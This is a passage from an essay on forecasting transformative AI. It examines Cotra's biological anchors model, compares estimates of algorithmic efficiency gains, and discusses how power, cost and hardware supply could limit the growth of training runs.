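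One commenter defended Cotra on test-time compute, arguing that longer thinking has to be paid for with every answer and soon costs more than hiring a person on hard problems, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. That seems fair on cost, but it leaves a gap in Cotra's framework. She treated training as the expense that decides when transformative AI arrives, and developers have since found they can get some of the same ability by spending more on running a model.

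The criticism of the evolution anchor is persuasive, but that anchor carries only a tenth of the weight. The medium-horizon anchor is much less strange and gives a date of 2031 once the growth rate is corrected. The rejoinder is stronger on the compute requirement, which Cotra could not check in 2020 and nobody can check now.

### What better algorithms do to a fraction of a brain

A chip with one percent of the brain's FLOP/s doesn't get faster, but its owner can do more with it every year as algorithms improve. Researchers measure this improvement by tracking how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained several image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower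 progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no machine yet performs. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Alexander explains the error by saying that AlexNet's task was easy by then, so most of the simple improvements had already been made, and that progress on hard tasks is much faster. The earlier study may also have measured too slow a rate, because in 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found a halving time of about nine months for image recognition as well.

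*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress in language models, from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues. The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for one lifetime of training compute if it had held from 2020 to 2026.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time to halve the requirement | What 10^24 FLOP in 2026 is worth in 2020 lifetimes |
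|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, as Alexander gives it | 1.3 times | 32 months | 5 |
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | 8 months | 500 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 7.5 months | 700 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 6 months | 4,000 |

Small differences between the three recent estimates grow to a factor of eight over six years. The estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI's is about the computation used in training. Gundlach and colleagues started from the falling prices of AI models and divided out the falling price of hardware. Amodei called his figure a guess. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three teams had measured the same quantity.

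*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calculates that OpenAI could now train a model as good as GPT-3 with 170 times less computation. If efficiency tripled each year, that gain would take a little under five years. The training would then be equivalent to about three weeks of brain activity, down from ten years. One V100 runs at a tenth of the brain's rate, by Carlsmith's estimate. At peak speed, and leaving aside its small memory, it would have needed about 95 years for the original training and would now need less than seven months.

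This effect also let old personal computers catch up with Kasparov, and it strengthens the argument that small fractions grow quickly. If only hardware improves, a machine with one percent of the brain's capacity needs almost seven doublings to match it. But if the efficiency of its programs doubles every eight months, the same machine could do a hundred times as much in four and a half years without new hardware.

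But these rates come from abilities that machines already have. Nobody knows how much less computation it takes to train a machine equal to a person in every respect, because nobody has trained one. The figures may also understate progress, since they record reductions in the computation needed for old abilities and leave out new abilities that no earlier method could have produced.

Gains of threefold a year may not continue, either. Cotra's limit for the medium horizon was a thousandfold improvement on the methods of 2020, which developers would reach at that rate in a little over six years, or about now. The date of 2031 depends on at least another fiftyfold improvement beyond that limit. Her limit was a guess, but if it is about right, training would still take 3 × 10^31 FLOP, 60,000 times as much as Grok 4 used.

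### How large training runs can get

Epoch AI found that data-centre campuses of the size companies were already discussing could power training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 to 300,000 lifetimes. *Slowdown After 2028* projects about 5 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028, on systems that cost $140 billion each. Such a system would do a lifetime's computation in 67 seconds.

Money may limit growth before electricity does. On the same projection, continuing the trend to 2030 would require a system costing $770 billion, which probably no one will build unless AI has become much more capable by then. Once spending levels off, training runs can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Their growth would fall from a factor of about 3.55 a year to 1.4, and matching the proportional increase of the six years up to 2028 would take another 22 years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the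 computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That is already slower than the growth of the largest training runs, so if those keep growing at 3.55, they will take up an ever larger share of the supply.

Whether progress would slow as much as hardware growth depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without it. If researchers kept improving them threefold a year, effective compute would still grow about 4.2 times a year, faster than Cotra assumed in 2020. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the benefits of many ideas appear only in large models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) therefore model algorithmic progress as driven partly by investment in computing, so that when this investment slows, algorithmic progress slows too. If the halving time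 for algorithms lengthened in step with the doubling time for hardware, effective compute would grow by only about 1.9 times a year. A thousandfold gap, which takes three years to close at the recent pace, would then take eleven.
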